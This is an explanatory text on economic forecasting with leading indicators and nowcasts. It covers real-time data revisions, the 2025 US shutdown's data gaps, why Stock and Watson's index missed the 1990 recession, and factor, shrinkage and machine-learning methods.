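Earlier tests of the leading index had used revised data, even when they forecast periods outside the sample. Diebold and Rudebusch (1991), in *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, instead reconstructed the data forecasters had on each date. Their companion chapter, *Turning point prediction with the composite leading index* (1991), describes a data set of more than 70,000 entries, with every preliminary, revised and final value of the index since 1968. For each month up to 1988, Diebold and Rudebusch estimated equations that predict industrial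 production from its own past and from the index as it then stood, and compared the forecasts with those from past production alone.

The revised index improved forecasts substantially, but the improvement disappeared when forecasts used the version available at the time. In many cases, past production alone then gave the best forecasts. Diebold and Rudebusch suspected that the index's makers had chosen components for their fit to past business cycles, which would explain why the index did well only in hindsight.

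McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who both worked for the Conference Board, tested that suspicion in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (2003), with data extended to 2002. They used 36 equations to predict growth in the coincident index, instead of industrial production, one, three and six months ahead. The table, calculated from their results, shows the average squared error with the leading index divided by the error without it.

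| Forecast period | Components | With the latest revised index | With the index available at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–88 | As published | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 1989–2002 | As published | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1989–2002 | 1989 list throughout | 0.86 | 1.02 |
| 1989–2002 | 1996 list throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 |

For 1968–88, the revised index cuts the average squared forecast error by 37 percent. The version available to forecasters at the time cuts it by only 8 percent, which lowers the root mean squared error (RMSE) by 4 percent.

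The list of components never changes in the last two rows, so the gap between the columns comes almost entirely from revised source data. Using the data available at the time made the 1996 list only slightly worse, but it made the 1989 list useless. The two lists do equally well on revised data, whereas one would expect the 1996 list to do better if the Conference Board had picked its components for their fit to history. The 1996 list's advantage on the data available at the time also arises after 1996, when the list had already been chosen. For 1989–96 alone, the ratios are 0.84 for the 1989 list and 0.83 for the 1996 list.

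But Heij and colleagues point out that most of these equations were not true forecasts. Many predicted growth over a six- or nine-month period when several of those months had already passed, and used data from those months. When Heij and colleagues predicted only future growth, for 1989–2009, the leading index reduced the average squared error of industrial production forecasts by 7 to 15 percent but did not improve forecasts of the coincident index. Both results are the opposite of what the earlier studies had found.

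Part of the explanation is that Diebold and Rudebusch used final figures for past production alongside the index as first published. The rival forecast, which used only past production, therefore had better data than any forecaster had at the time. In the published version of their study, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), Heij and colleagues conclude that this mixture hides the index's predictive ability. Revisions to industrial production also became smaller after 1989. Diebold and Rudebusch's warning about revised data holds up well, but their finding that the index was no help may apply only to their period and method.

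Revisions can also affect the recession signal. According to the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index May 2025* (2025), the signal appeared in the May 2025 figures partly because April's fall had been revised to a much larger one. Revisions do not explain every failure, however, and were only a small part of why Stock and Watson missed the 1990 recession.

### How a nowcast uses an unfinished quarter

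A nowcast is an estimate of growth in the current or just-ended quarter, made before the official figure appears. On any day, some series run to last month and others stop a month or two earlier. Bouwman and Jacobs (2005), in *Forecasting with real-time macroeconomic data*, call this the ragged edge. Ignoring the newest figures until every series has caught up would waste the most timely information.

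The New York Fed's model avoids this in four steps.

1. It estimates a few common factors from all the series, using whatever each one has available.
2. It uses the factors to predict every missing figure, including GDP and the next release of each series.
3. When a release comes out, it subtracts its own prediction. The difference is the surprise.
4. It multiplies the surprise by a weight, which reflects how informative and timely the series is, and adds the result to the GDP estimate.

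The table shows the main releases in the week to 17 May 2019, when the estimate for second-quarter growth fell from 2.20 to 1.79 percent.

| Release | Predicted | Published | Surprise | Weight | Change in GDP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production, April (% change) | 0.19 | −0.51 | −0.70 | 0.356 | −0.25 |
| Capacity utilisation, April (change in points) | 0.11 | −0.54 | −0.65 | 0.462 | −0.30 |
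| Retail sales, April (% change) | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.232 | −0.09 |
| Housing starts, April (% change) | −0.98 | 5.74 | 6.72 | 0.019 | 0.13 |
| New York factory survey, May (index) | 9.5 | 17.8 | 8.3 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| Philadelphia factory survey, May (index) | 10.8 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 0.006 | 0.03 |

The model had predicted a 0.19 percent rise in industrial production, but production fell by 0.51 percent. This surprise of −0.70, multiplied by 0.356, lowered estimated GDP growth by 0.25 points. Capacity utilisation, which comes from the same report and reflects the same weak month, brought the total reduction from that report to 0.55 points. The smaller releases that week and revisions to older data roughly cancelled out.

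A release changes the GDP estimate only if it differs from the model's prediction. ISM's manufacturing PMI for April was 52.8, which normally means that factories are growing, but it lowered the estimate by 0.17 points because the model had predicted 54.8.

The weight of a series changes during the quarter. A one-point surprise in the April PMI moved the second-quarter estimate by 0.083 points, while a one-point surprise in the March PMI had moved the first-quarter estimate by only 0.017. Part of the difference comes from the arithmetic behind Koenig's weighted average, in which the first month of a quarter counts three times as much as the last. The rest probably arises because the model already had official data for January and February when the March PMI came out.

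A nowcast can be wrong even when nearly all the monthly data are available. On 26 April 2019, the New York Fed's nowcast of first-quarter GDP growth was 1.4 percent, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis published an estimate of 3.2 percent the same day. One quarter is little evidence, however, and the New York Fed's *Just Released* (2016) cites research in which such models are about as accurate as the best human forecasters, or better. The model also depends on the economy behaving roughly as it did before. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) explains that the bank suspended the model in September 2021 because the pandemic's huge swings had made it hard to estimate, and relaunched a modified version in 2023.

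The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model fills in the missing source data for each part of GDP and then combines the parts. According to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), a test of language models as nowcasters, GDPNow updates only when major data arrive, while the New York Fed's nowcast updates weekly.

### The American shutdown of autumn 2025

Both models depend on regular official statistics. The American government's funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, and most federal statistical work stopped for about six weeks. The table draws on BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations*, TradingView's *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown* (2025) and the Conference Board's announcements.

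| Release | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, September | 3 October | Appeared 20 November |
| Consumer prices, September | 15 October | Appeared 24 October |
| GDP, third quarter | 30 October | Appeared 23 December |
| Employment, October | 7 November | Payroll figures appeared 16 December; no unemployment rate |
| Consumer prices, October | 13 November | No overall index |
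| Producer prices, October | 14 November | Appeared 14 January |
| Consumer prices, November | 10 December | Appeared 18 December, without a monthly change |
| Leading index, December | About 20 January | Appeared 19 February |

During the 2025 government shutdown, BLS made an exception for September's consumer price report because the Social Security Administration needed it to set the next year's pensions (Reuters, *US to publish September CPI report this month despite government shutdown*, 2025).

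Most of the information was late, but some was never collected. BLS could still get October's payroll figures from employers afterwards, but it did not ask households about their work in October later, and it could not collect most of that month's prices. BLS prints a dash for the missing month in its tables. The November price index showed that prices had risen 0.2 percent since September, but not how much of the rise came in each month.

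Private surveys continued, and for a while forecasters had little else. The Atlanta Fed based its GDPNow update of 7 October on ISM's services survey alone and then postponed the next one, according to investingLive's *Atlanta Fed GDPNow growth estimate for Q3 remains at 3.8%* (2025). In *When the Government Shuts Down, the Data Goes Dark*, the independent forecaster 4lights counted about 27 percent of the usual 240 data points as missing from a GDP nowcast. Regional Federal Reserve surveys were a poor substitute for the jobs report because their results conflicted. In October, manufacturing employment was falling in the Richmond survey, growing more slowly in the Philadelphia and Kansas City surveys, and growing faster in the Dallas and New York surveys, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*.

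The Conference Board published the leading index for October and November together. For December, it estimated two of the four components of the coincident index, personal income and sales, and it would not set a date for the next release until it knew when the Census Bureau would publish its data (The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Continued to Decline in December* (2026)). Other compilers suspended their indicators. The Daily Economy expected its own to return in early 2026 at the earliest (*Business Conditions Monthly September 2025* (2025)).

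Forecasts of third-quarter growth made during the shutdown were all too low. The first official figure, in December, was 4.3 percent.

| Nowcast for the third quarter of 2025 | Date | Estimate (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | 31 October | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| Bank of America | 14 November | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| GDPNow | 6 November | 4.0 | 0.3 |

The New York Fed had estimated a 50 percent chance of growth between 1.32 and 3.41 percent, according to Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*. Calculated Risk (2025) reported in *Q3 GDP Tracking* that Bank of America's estimate had not changed all week because no data had come out.

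The missing data can explain only part of these errors. Most figures for July and August had appeared before the shutdown, and the three estimates differed by up to 1.65 points although the forecasters had much the same official statistics. Misses this large also happen when data are plentiful. GDPNow's estimates for the first quarter of 2025 ranged from 3.9 percent in early February to −3.7 percent on 1 April (Atlanta Fed, 2025). The final estimate was −2.7 percent, and the official figure the next day was −0.3 percent. The main reason for the miss was a surge in gold imports, which the model counted but GDP largely excludes.

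The shutdown disrupted official inflation figures as well as forecasts. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's nowcast put twelve-month inflation in October at 2.96 percent (Fox Business' *Shutdown delays October inflation report*), but there is no official figure to compare it with. For November, economists had expected about 3.1 percent, but BLS reported 2.7 percent. Part of that gap probably arose because BLS had no October rent survey and its method in effect recorded no rent increase for that month. The forecasters may therefore have been closer to true inflation than the published figure suggests.

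The gap also affected later forecasts. The Cleveland Fed's model needs monthly inflation rates as inputs, so the bank used the model itself to estimate October's rate (Cleveland Fed, *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI*, 2025). This estimate keeps the model running but adds no new information about October. BLS also lost some of the 2025 household spending data that it uses to weight the CPI, and in June 2026 it announced that it would adjust the weights on the remaining survey answers to compensate.

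## Testing whether the indicators or the model were at fault: the 1990 recession

The American economy went into recession in July 1990. James Stock and Mark Watson's leading index, which they had published every month since May 1989, still predicted healthy growth in August. To find out what had gone wrong, Stock and Watson varied the model and the indicators separately, which makes 1990 a good case for judging which was at fault.

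If another formula would have predicted the recession from the same indicators, the original formula was at fault. If the original formula does much better with other indicators, the problem was missing information. A change in the economy is harder to identify as the cause because, as Hendry and Mizon showed, a shift and an omitted series can produce identical forecast errors.

### A good record and a very large miss

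Stock and Watson had estimated their model on data up to September 1988, so its forecasts after that date were a real test. The model performed well at first. Its forecasts made between October 1988 and April 1990 had an RMSE of 1.35 percentage points, less than half the 2.89 for the years used to fit it. When interest rates rose in the winter of 1988–89, the model's probability of a recession six months later climbed to 32 percent. The probability fell again as rates eased, and no recession followed.

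On data through August 1990, the model predicted that the coincident index would grow at an annual rate of 3.6 percent over the next six months. The index fell at a rate of 7.3 percent, so the forecast was 10.9 points too high. The coincident index swings more than output does, and Stock and Watson estimate the relation as:

GNP growth = 1.3 + 0.58 × (growth in the coincident index)

Gross national product (GNP) is a measure similar to GDP. On this scale, the model predicted growth of about 3.4 percent and the outcome corresponds to a fall of about 2.9 percent, which is still an error of more than 6 percentage points.

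The recession probabilities were just as reassuring. On data for July, August, September and October, the model put the chance of a recession six months later at 2, 2, 3 and 9 percent. Users had good reason to trust such low numbers. Between 1962 and 1988, the model had given a probability below 25 percent in 251 months, and only four of those forecasts were for months that turned out to be in recession. The model was much better at detecting the recession once it had begun. Its estimate of the probability that the economy was already in recession rose from 28 percent on October's data to 80 percent on November's.

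### Same indicators, different models

The model needed a definition of recession to turn growth forecasts into recession probabilities. It counted the economy as in recession if growth in the coincident index stayed below a threshold for six months in a row, or for seven months out of nine. Stock and Watson tried looser definitions. Allowing recessions as short as four months raised September's probability from 3 percent to between 6 and 7 percent. The probability rose to 13 percent when they instead raised the threshold so that two quarters of GNP growth below 1.3 percent would count as a recession. The growth forecast was too optimistic for any sensible definition to produce a recession warning.

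Revised data didn't improve the forecasts either. Estimates of October's fall in industrial production ranged from 7.6 percent to almost 11 percent at an annual rate, but the revisions typically changed the leading index by less than 0.4 points. The index relied heavily on interest rates and exchange rates, which statisticians don't revise, and the latest output figures have little influence on a forecast six months ahead.

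Another possibility was that the model, with so many coefficients, had fitted chance patterns in the past data. To test this, Stock and Watson built much simpler indexes from the same seven indicators, in two steps.

1. For each indicator, regress growth in the coincident index over the next six months on the indicator's last six monthly values and the last three monthly growth rates of the coincident index. This gives seven separate forecasts.
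2. Average the seven forecasts, either with equal weights or with weights estimated from past data.

The table gives the RMSE of growth forecasts made from May to August 1990. It also includes results for two other lists of indicators, described below.

| Formula | Original seven indicators | Alternative list from mid-1990 | Seven indicators picked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.62 | 5.24 | not reported |
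| Separate forecasts, equal weights | 7.54 | 7.07 | not reported |
| Separate forecasts, estimated weights | 8.36 | 6.23 | 4.41 |

With the original indicators, all three formulas did badly. Predicting average growth every month would have given an RMSE of 7.61, so the seven indicators did not improve the forecasts in those four months. Between 1962 and 1988, they had reduced the RMSE from 4.38 to 2.76.

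Kenneth Wallis, in a comment published with the study, objected that the model was linear, although recessions and expansions seem to follow different patterns. Stock and Watson had found a sign of nonlinearity, because the length of a recession so far helped to predict the model's errors. But that effect was confined to downturns and very short horizons, so it could hardly have provided a warning in August. The simpler indexes they compared with the model were also linear, so their comparison doesn't rule out that some nonlinear formula would have done better. Still, it would be surprising if one had produced a warning from interest-rate spreads that looked normal that summer.

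### A regression for missing indicators

Stock and Watson also used a regression to look for series that the model should have included. It is the test that Fildes and Stekler describe, applied to recession probabilities:

R − P = α + β₀ × (latest value) + β₁ × (value one month earlier) + β₂ × (value two months earlier) + remainder

R is 1 if the economy is in recession in the month being forecast and 0 otherwise. P is the probability of recession that the model gave, and the values are those of the candidate series. If P was 0.03 and a recession came, the error is 0.97. If help-wanted advertising tended to drop before such errors, the β coefficients would differ from zero, and adding the series could have improved the forecast.

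The table shows p-values for forecasts six months ahead. A p-value is the probability of finding a relation at least this strong if the series had no connection with the errors. Economists usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a connection. The regressions for the earlier period included more past values.

| Candidate series | 1962 to September 1988 | October 1988 to February 1991 |
|---|---|---|
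| Help-wanted advertising | 0.76 | below 0.001 |
| Share prices | 0.44 | below 0.001 |
| Price of crude oil | 0.78 | 0.002 |
| Consumer expectations | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| PMI new orders | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Before the failure, the test gave no reason to add any of these series, but afterwards it gave strong evidence for adding three of them. It also showed that the errors were related to building permits, exchange rates and the ten-year Treasury yield. These were already in the model, so part of the problem was how it weighted them.

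These results are weaker than the small p-values suggest. The later period contains fewer than five separate six-month spells, and almost anything that moved sharply in the summer of 1990 would be related to errors that large. Stock and Watson say that explaining part of such errors is not hard. Oil prices, for example, pass the test easily, but a forecast based on them had an RMSE of 8.51 for May to August 1990, worse than predicting average growth.

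### Same model, different indicators

A more demanding check is to put other indicators into the model and see what it would have predicted. Stock and Watson had been tracking one alternative list since the middle of 1990. It kept building permits, unfilled orders and the exchange rate, but replaced the interest rates and part-time work with weekly hours, capacity utilisation, help-wanted advertising and the share of companies reporting slower deliveries. In the original model, this list reduced the RMSE from 7.62 to 5.24. With equal weights, it reduced the RMSE only from 7.54 to 7.07, so the benefit also depended on the formula.

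In a wider search after the recession, the best-fitting set of indicators without interest rates or exchange rates consisted of building permits, weekly hours, help-wanted advertising, slower deliveries, share prices, the PMI new orders index and consumer expectations. In the simple formula with estimated weights, these indicators had an RMSE of 4.41, almost half below the 8.36 that the original indicators produced in the same formula.

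Stock and Watson then put the seven new indicators into the original model and estimated coefficients for them, changing nothing else. The probability of a recession six months later became 84 percent with July's data, 89 percent with August's, 92 percent with September's and 91 percent with October's. The October figure was too high, because it referred to April 1991 and the recession ended in March.

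Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August, so most of the data behind the July figure could not reflect the invasion. The figure therefore suggests that the economy was already weakening. Share prices are an exception, because the model used their August value, and they fell that month.

### What the PMI added

The table compares forecasts that each use a single indicator along with past growth in the coincident index. The final row is the forecast of average growth.

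| Indicator | RMSE, 1962 to September 1988 | RMSE, May to August 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper–bill spread | 2.97 | 9.30 |
| Inflation-adjusted M2 | 3.54 | 4.74 |
| Ten-year minus one-year Treasury yield | 3.68 | 7.99 |
| Building permits | 3.81 | 5.09 |
| Share prices | 3.92 | 7.22 |
| Help-wanted advertising | 3.95 | 5.14 |
| Consumer expectations | 4.00 | 5.95 |
| PMI new orders | 4.05 | 6.24 |
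| Headline PMI | 4.21 | 7.54 |
| None (average growth) | 4.38 | 7.61 |

The new orders index reduced the 1990 RMSE by 18 percent compared with predicting average growth, while the headline PMI barely reduced it. Koenig later found the headline index the better guide to GDP growth within a quarter. New orders may be more useful for forecasting six months ahead, since companies take orders before they produce the goods.

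New orders also appeared in 13 of the 15 best-fitting sets without interest rates or exchange rates, but had a p-value of 0.49 in the regression for missing indicators. These results are compatible because an index can contribute to a good combination without explaining another model's errors by itself. The evidence supports including new orders among several indicators, but with an RMSE above 6, it was far too inaccurate to rely on alone.

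### Would anyone have chosen these indicators?

The paper–bill spread, the gap between the interest rates on commercial paper and Treasury bills, was the best single predictor up to 1988 and one of the worst in 1990. A forecaster who chose indicators by their record would have chosen it, as Stock and Watson did for their leading index. In *New Indexes of Coincident and Leading Economic Indicators* (1989), they reported that interest-rate spreads were particularly useful. Only two of the seven indicators in their index were also in the official leading index.

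After the recession, Stock and Watson ran a wider search using 15 candidate indicators, including both the interest-rate series and series that had done well in 1990. They ranked all 16,383 combinations of up to seven indicators by how well they fitted the data up to September 1988. All of the top 15 combinations contained the paper–bill spread, and all but one had an RMSE above 6 in 1990. These 15 also all contained the new orders index, one of the better indicators in 1990, but the earlier data had also favoured the spread that would distort the forecast.

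Stock and Watson got good results only after removing interest rates and exchange rates from the list, and they acknowledge that they did so because those series had failed. They also report that the successful set of seven series would have given hardly any warning of the recessions that began in 1969 and 1973, and only ambiguous signals before those of 1980 and 1981. Series that the model was missing should have worked in earlier downturns too, so the evidence for these seven is weak.

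Using all 41 indicators would not have solved the problem of choosing among them, because most gave no warning of the recession and diluted the signal from the few that did. An index that weighted them equally had an RMSE of 7.4 in 1990. An index with estimated weights had an RMSE of 7.0, although it had fitted the earlier data very closely, with an RMSE of 2.2.

Christopher Sims had seen the danger beforehand, in a comment on Stock and Watson's original 1989 paper. He pointed out that three of the seven indicators were functions of interest rates and that the paper–bill spread dominated the index. In his own regressions, the spread helped to predict output in 1969–88 (p = 0.002), but not clearly in 1950–67 (p = 0.14). He doubted that it was wise to rely so heavily on a relation that economists only partly understood and that seemed to matter mainly in the previous 20 years.

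Sims also suggested a better test. The designers could have repeated their whole procedure, including the choice of indicators, year by year from 1971 to 1988, and recorded how well each version forecast what came next. That would have measured the risk that the chosen indicators later stop working, a risk the usual measures of fit leave out.

### A recession without tight money

The failure has another possible explanation. Before earlier recessions, the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply and the spreads had moved accordingly, but in 1990 the spreads did not. The table shows both spreads in the month before each recession began, except for the 1990 yield gap, which is for July itself.

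| Start of recession | Ten-year minus one-year Treasury yield (points) | Paper–bill spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
| November 1973 | −0.61 | 1.60 |
| January 1980 | −1.59 | 0.96 |
| July 1981 | −1.39 | 1.13 |
| July 1990 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

In the 1992 draft of their study, Stock and Watson write that an important source of the error was their use of financial indicators in a recession that did not follow especially tight monetary policy. The recession instead followed a fall in consumer and business confidence and the prospect of war in the Gulf.

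Friedman and Kuttner (1998), in *Indicator Properties of the Paper–Bill Spread*, examined why this spread had failed. They estimated a system of six equations for output, prices, the federal funds rate, default risk, the quantities of short-term debt and the spread. For each variable, they isolated the movements the system could not predict and traced their effect on the spread. In the years before July 1990, unexpected changes in the federal funds rate were small and mostly downward, which supports the view that tight money was not the immediate cause of the recession.

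They also found that the spread had been moving for reasons unrelated to the business cycle. Investors don't regard commercial paper and Treasury bills as interchangeable, so a large supply of paper relative to bills raises the interest rate on paper. From 1987 to mid-1989, companies and banks issued a lot of short-term debt while a smaller budget deficit limited the supply of bills, so the spread was wide even though no recession came. Then the supply of paper fell relative to bills, and the spread narrowed just before the 1990 recession.

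A forecaster could have followed those quantities, so missing information was again partly at fault. But correcting for them would not have brought the spread up to its usual level before a recession. Friedman and Kuttner estimate that they lowered the spread by at most about 0.25 points around the time of the recession. Adding that to June's 0.43 gives 0.68, still below the average of 0.88 in the six months before recessions since 1959. The absence of tight money has to account for much of the remaining gap.

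The indicators were wrong, and the relation between interest rates and output had also changed. New indicators helped predict the 1990 recession, which they would not have done if the changed relation were the only problem. But they mostly failed to predict the earlier recessions, so missing indicators were not the only problem either. While the Federal Reserve was causing the recessions, a model could leave out consumer expectations with little loss of accuracy, because interest rates already signaled the downturns. The 1990 recession had a different cause, so the same omission led to larger errors, an example of what Hendry calls induced change.

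Forecasters still had reason to use interest rates. In *Predicting U.S. recessions*, Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin compared many financial and other indicators at horizons of one to eight quarters. Beyond one quarter, the slope of the yield curve was the best single predictor, and it usually did better alone than in combination with other variables. *Why did forecasters fail to predict the 1990 recession?* (1999) examines public and private forecasts and concludes that data problems may have contributed to the errors, but that individuals might have been able to predict the recession.

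### The same question in 2001

The 2001 recession was a new test for the indicators that had performed best in the 1990 recession, because it had not been used to select them. In *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, Stock and Watson (2003) tested 37 indicators one at a time. Each model predicted output growth from past output growth and one indicator, and they re-estimated it every quarter using only data for earlier periods. However, they used revised data, which may make some of the results look better than they should.

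The table compares the two recessions. Each figure is an average squared error divided by that of a benchmark, so a figure below 1 is an improvement on the benchmark. The 1990 figures, calculated from the RMSEs in the earlier study, use average growth as the benchmark and cover only four forecasts. The 2001 figures use past growth as the benchmark and cover forecasts of GDP growth two quarters ahead, from 1999 to 2002.

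| Indicator | 1990 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted M2 | 0.39 | 2.06 |
| Building permits | 0.45 | 1.30 |
| Consumer expectations | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Share prices | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Weekly hours in manufacturing | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| New unemployment claims | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| Slope of the yield curve | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Paper–bill spread | 1.49 | 1.31 |

The three indicators in the table that did best in 1990 all made forecasts worse in 2001. A forecaster who had replaced interest rates with permits and consumer expectations after 1990 would have been unprepared for the next recession. The yield curve, which had failed in 1990, worked again in 2001. Long-term rates were below the federal funds rate from June 2000 to March 2001, the month the recession began. Even so, forecasts based on the yield curve and share prices showed growth slowing but not turning negative.

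The 2001 recession had yet another cause. It began with companies cutting investment, especially in information technology, while households kept spending, which explains why permits and consumer expectations stayed high. Orders for capital goods, the obvious indicator for an investment slump, fell only when GDP did and gave no warning. The spread between risky and safe corporate bonds did well, with a ratio of 0.76. Economists had proposed it after 1990 as a substitute for the paper–bill spread, though it had also wrongly predicted a slowdown in 1998.

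Professional forecasters, who could use any of these series and their own judgement, also did badly. In the last quarter of 2000, the median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's survey was 3.3 percent growth in the following quarter, and forecasters put the chance of a fall in GDP at 11 percent on average. GDP fell by 0.6 percent, according to data available in early 2003. A year later, forecasters put the chance of a fall in the current quarter at 82 percent, but GDP grew by 2.7 percent.

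Stock and Watson see no way a forecaster in 1999 could have known which indicators would work. Averaging the forecasts from all of them reduced the mean squared error by only 5 percent, far less than the best indicators did, but it did not require knowing in advance which indicators would be best.

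## What happens when more information is added

A forecaster who can't know in advance which indicators will work could use all of them. American researchers have a public database for this purpose, FRED-MD, with more than 130 monthly series on jobs, output, orders, prices, credit and financial markets. But the forecaster then has to estimate a weight for every series from a short history, as with the ten components of the leading index.

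### The cost of another coefficient

Suppose a forecaster has 20 years of quarterly data, or 80 observations, and fits an ordinary regression with a constant and k indicators. If the indicators are normally distributed and the true relation is stable, the expected squared error of the next forecast is:

σ² × (1 + 1/T) × (T − 2)/(T − k − 2)

Here T is the number of observations and σ² is the variance that the k indicators cannot explain. In the table, σ is 1, so a forecaster who knew the true weights would have an RMSE of 1.

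| Indicators in the regression | RMSE with 80 observations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 1.17 |
| 40 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 2.09 |

The first few indicators add little estimation error to the forecast. Each later one adds more than the one before, because less data is left to estimate each weight. Going from 5 indicators to 20 improves the forecast only if the extra 15 reduce σ² by more than a fifth. With 79 indicators, the regression fits the past perfectly even if all of them are random numbers, and with more than 79 it has no unique solution.

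Even monthly data provide too few observations to estimate a large forecasting model without restrictions. Using the last six values of 134 series requires 804 coefficients, but there are only 696 months from 1960 through 2017. Forecasters who use a large database therefore have to restrict the coefficients somehow.

### Condensing many series into a few factors

Stock and Watson's 1989 coincident index estimated the common movement, or factor, in four series. Factor models for large databases, which some papers call "diffusion index" models, estimate a few such factors from a hundred or more series.

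1. Convert each series to a form with a stable average, usually a growth rate, and standardise it.
2. Calculate the principal components. The first is the weighted average of all the series that accounts for as much of their total variation as possible, the second does the same for what remains, and so on.
3. Regress the outcome on its own past values and on recent values of the first few components.
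4. Put the latest values into the estimated equation.

The regression then has perhaps ten or twenty coefficients instead of hundreds. Averaging also reduces noise. If ten series each equal the common factor plus independent noise with a variance of 4, the noise in their average has a variance of 0.4.

But this depends on the noise being independent. Suppose the forecaster adds 30 series that are near copies of one of the original ten, such as employment in 30 branches of the same industry. That industry now makes up 31 of the 40 series, and the average becomes a worse estimate of the factor because the variance of its noise rises sixfold, to about 2.4.

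Jean Boivin and Serena Ng found this problem in real data. In their forecasts of American series, factors from as few as 40 preselected series often did as well as or better than factors from all 147. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) cites this result as one reason for not going beyond the FRED-MD database. Most other promptly published series are components of series already in the database.

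A factor can also hide a useful indicator. Principal components summarise the predictors without regard to the variable being forecast, so if only one series in a hundred gives warning of a recession, it will hardly affect the components. Jennifer Castle, Michael Clements and David Hendry forecast American GDP with a selection procedure that could choose both factors and individual variables. The advantage of factors was largest for the current quarter and the next few. Neither factors nor individual variables protected the forecasts from the location shift of the financial crisis.

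### Few predictors or many

Shrinkage keeps all the series but penalises large coefficients. The forecaster chooses the coefficients b that minimise:

sum of squared errors + λ × sum of [α|b| + (1 − α)b²]

A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero. Forecasters usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the data and checking its forecasts on the rest. The method is called ridge regression when α = 0 and the lasso when α = 1.

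Suppose two uncorrelated, standardised indicators have ordinary least squares coefficients of 0.5 and 0.1. A ridge penalty that halves the first coefficient also halves the second, giving 0.25 and 0.05. A lasso penalty that subtracts 0.2 from the first reduces the second to zero, giving 0.3 and 0. Ridge regression therefore shrinks the coefficients but keeps every series, while the lasso shrinks them and keeps only a few series.

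The better approach depends on whether a few series contain most of the useful information. Christine De Mol, Domenico Giannone and Lucrezia Reichlin found that ridge, lasso and factor forecasts were about equally accurate. Chi, Fan and colleagues explain in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) that ridge regression becomes equivalent to a factor model when the predictors are strongly correlated, as economic series are. The lasso's choice of series was unstable because a few new observations can decide which of two nearly interchangeable series it keeps.

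Giannone, Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri later used a method that lets the data determine how many predictors to include. They usually found that many different combinations of predictors, often long ones, predicted about equally well, rather than one short list standing out. They called the apparent success of short lists an "illusion of sparsity". So if a forecaster runs a lasso after a large forecast error and it now selects, say, building permits, that is weak evidence that permits were the missing information.

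The table shows how the three methods performed when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues gave them the same American data. Each figure is the method's RMSE divided by the RMSE of a linear model that uses only the variable's own past values.

| Method | Industrial production, 1 month | Industrial production, 12 months | Consumer prices, 1 month | Consumer prices, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
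| Lasso on all series | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Ridge on all series | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.29 |

At twelve months, only the factor model improved on forecasts based on the variable's own past. With ridge regression, the same 134 series raised the RMSE of inflation forecasts by 29 percent. A researcher who had tried only ridge regression might have concluded that the series contained no information about inflation a year ahead.

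The lasso did better than ridge in every column, which is hard to reconcile with the view that using many predictors is better. However, ridge did much better on industrial production at twelve months when Goulet Coulombe and colleagues applied it to the principal components instead of the original series, with a ratio of 0.93 against 1.03 for the lasso. Whether few or many predictors work better therefore depends partly on the form in which the data enter the model.

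### Averaging forecasts instead of merging data

Forecasters can also average the forecasts from many small regressions. If two unbiased forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has an error variance of 0.75. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 0.95. Averaging helped so little in 2001 because most indicators missed the recession in the same direction.

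Each added indicator doubles the number of possible regressions, because it can be included or left out. With 25 indicators, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million. Onorante and Raftery (2018), in *Dynamic Model Averaging in Large Model Spaces Using Dynamic Occam's Window*, handle this by keeping only the regressions that have recently predicted well. Each quarter they also try every regression that differs from one of these by a single indicator, so an indicator that drops out can return later.

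They used this method to estimate euro-area GDP growth over the past year from PMIs, prices, interest rates, measures of financial stress and other series. From 2003 to early 2014, the average absolute error was 0.33 percentage points, compared with 0.59 for a model based only on past GDP growth and 0.35 for the single best regression at each date. Most of the improvement therefore came from the indicators, and averaging added a little more.

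Onorante and Raftery also tried letting the coefficients change over time, but those forecasts overreacted to the crisis of 2008–09. They take this as a hint that new indicators had become relevant in the crisis, rather than that the relations had become strongly nonlinear. That would favour missing information over an unsuitable model class as the explanation, although the evidence is indirect and comes from a single crisis.

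### Trees, kernels and neural networks

The methods described so far usually give each series or factor a fixed weight. A regression tree instead splits past periods into groups. It might first separate quarters when new orders fell sharply from the rest, then split the first group by credit conditions. The forecast is the average outcome in the current quarter's group. A single tree is unstable, so a random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each built from a random part of the data, with each split limited to a random subset of the series.

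Kernel ridge regression measures how similar current conditions are to those in each past period:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2s²)

The distance is calculated from all the inputs together, and s determines how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Periods that resemble the present have the most influence on the forecast, so an indicator can matter a lot in a credit crunch and hardly at all in a boom.

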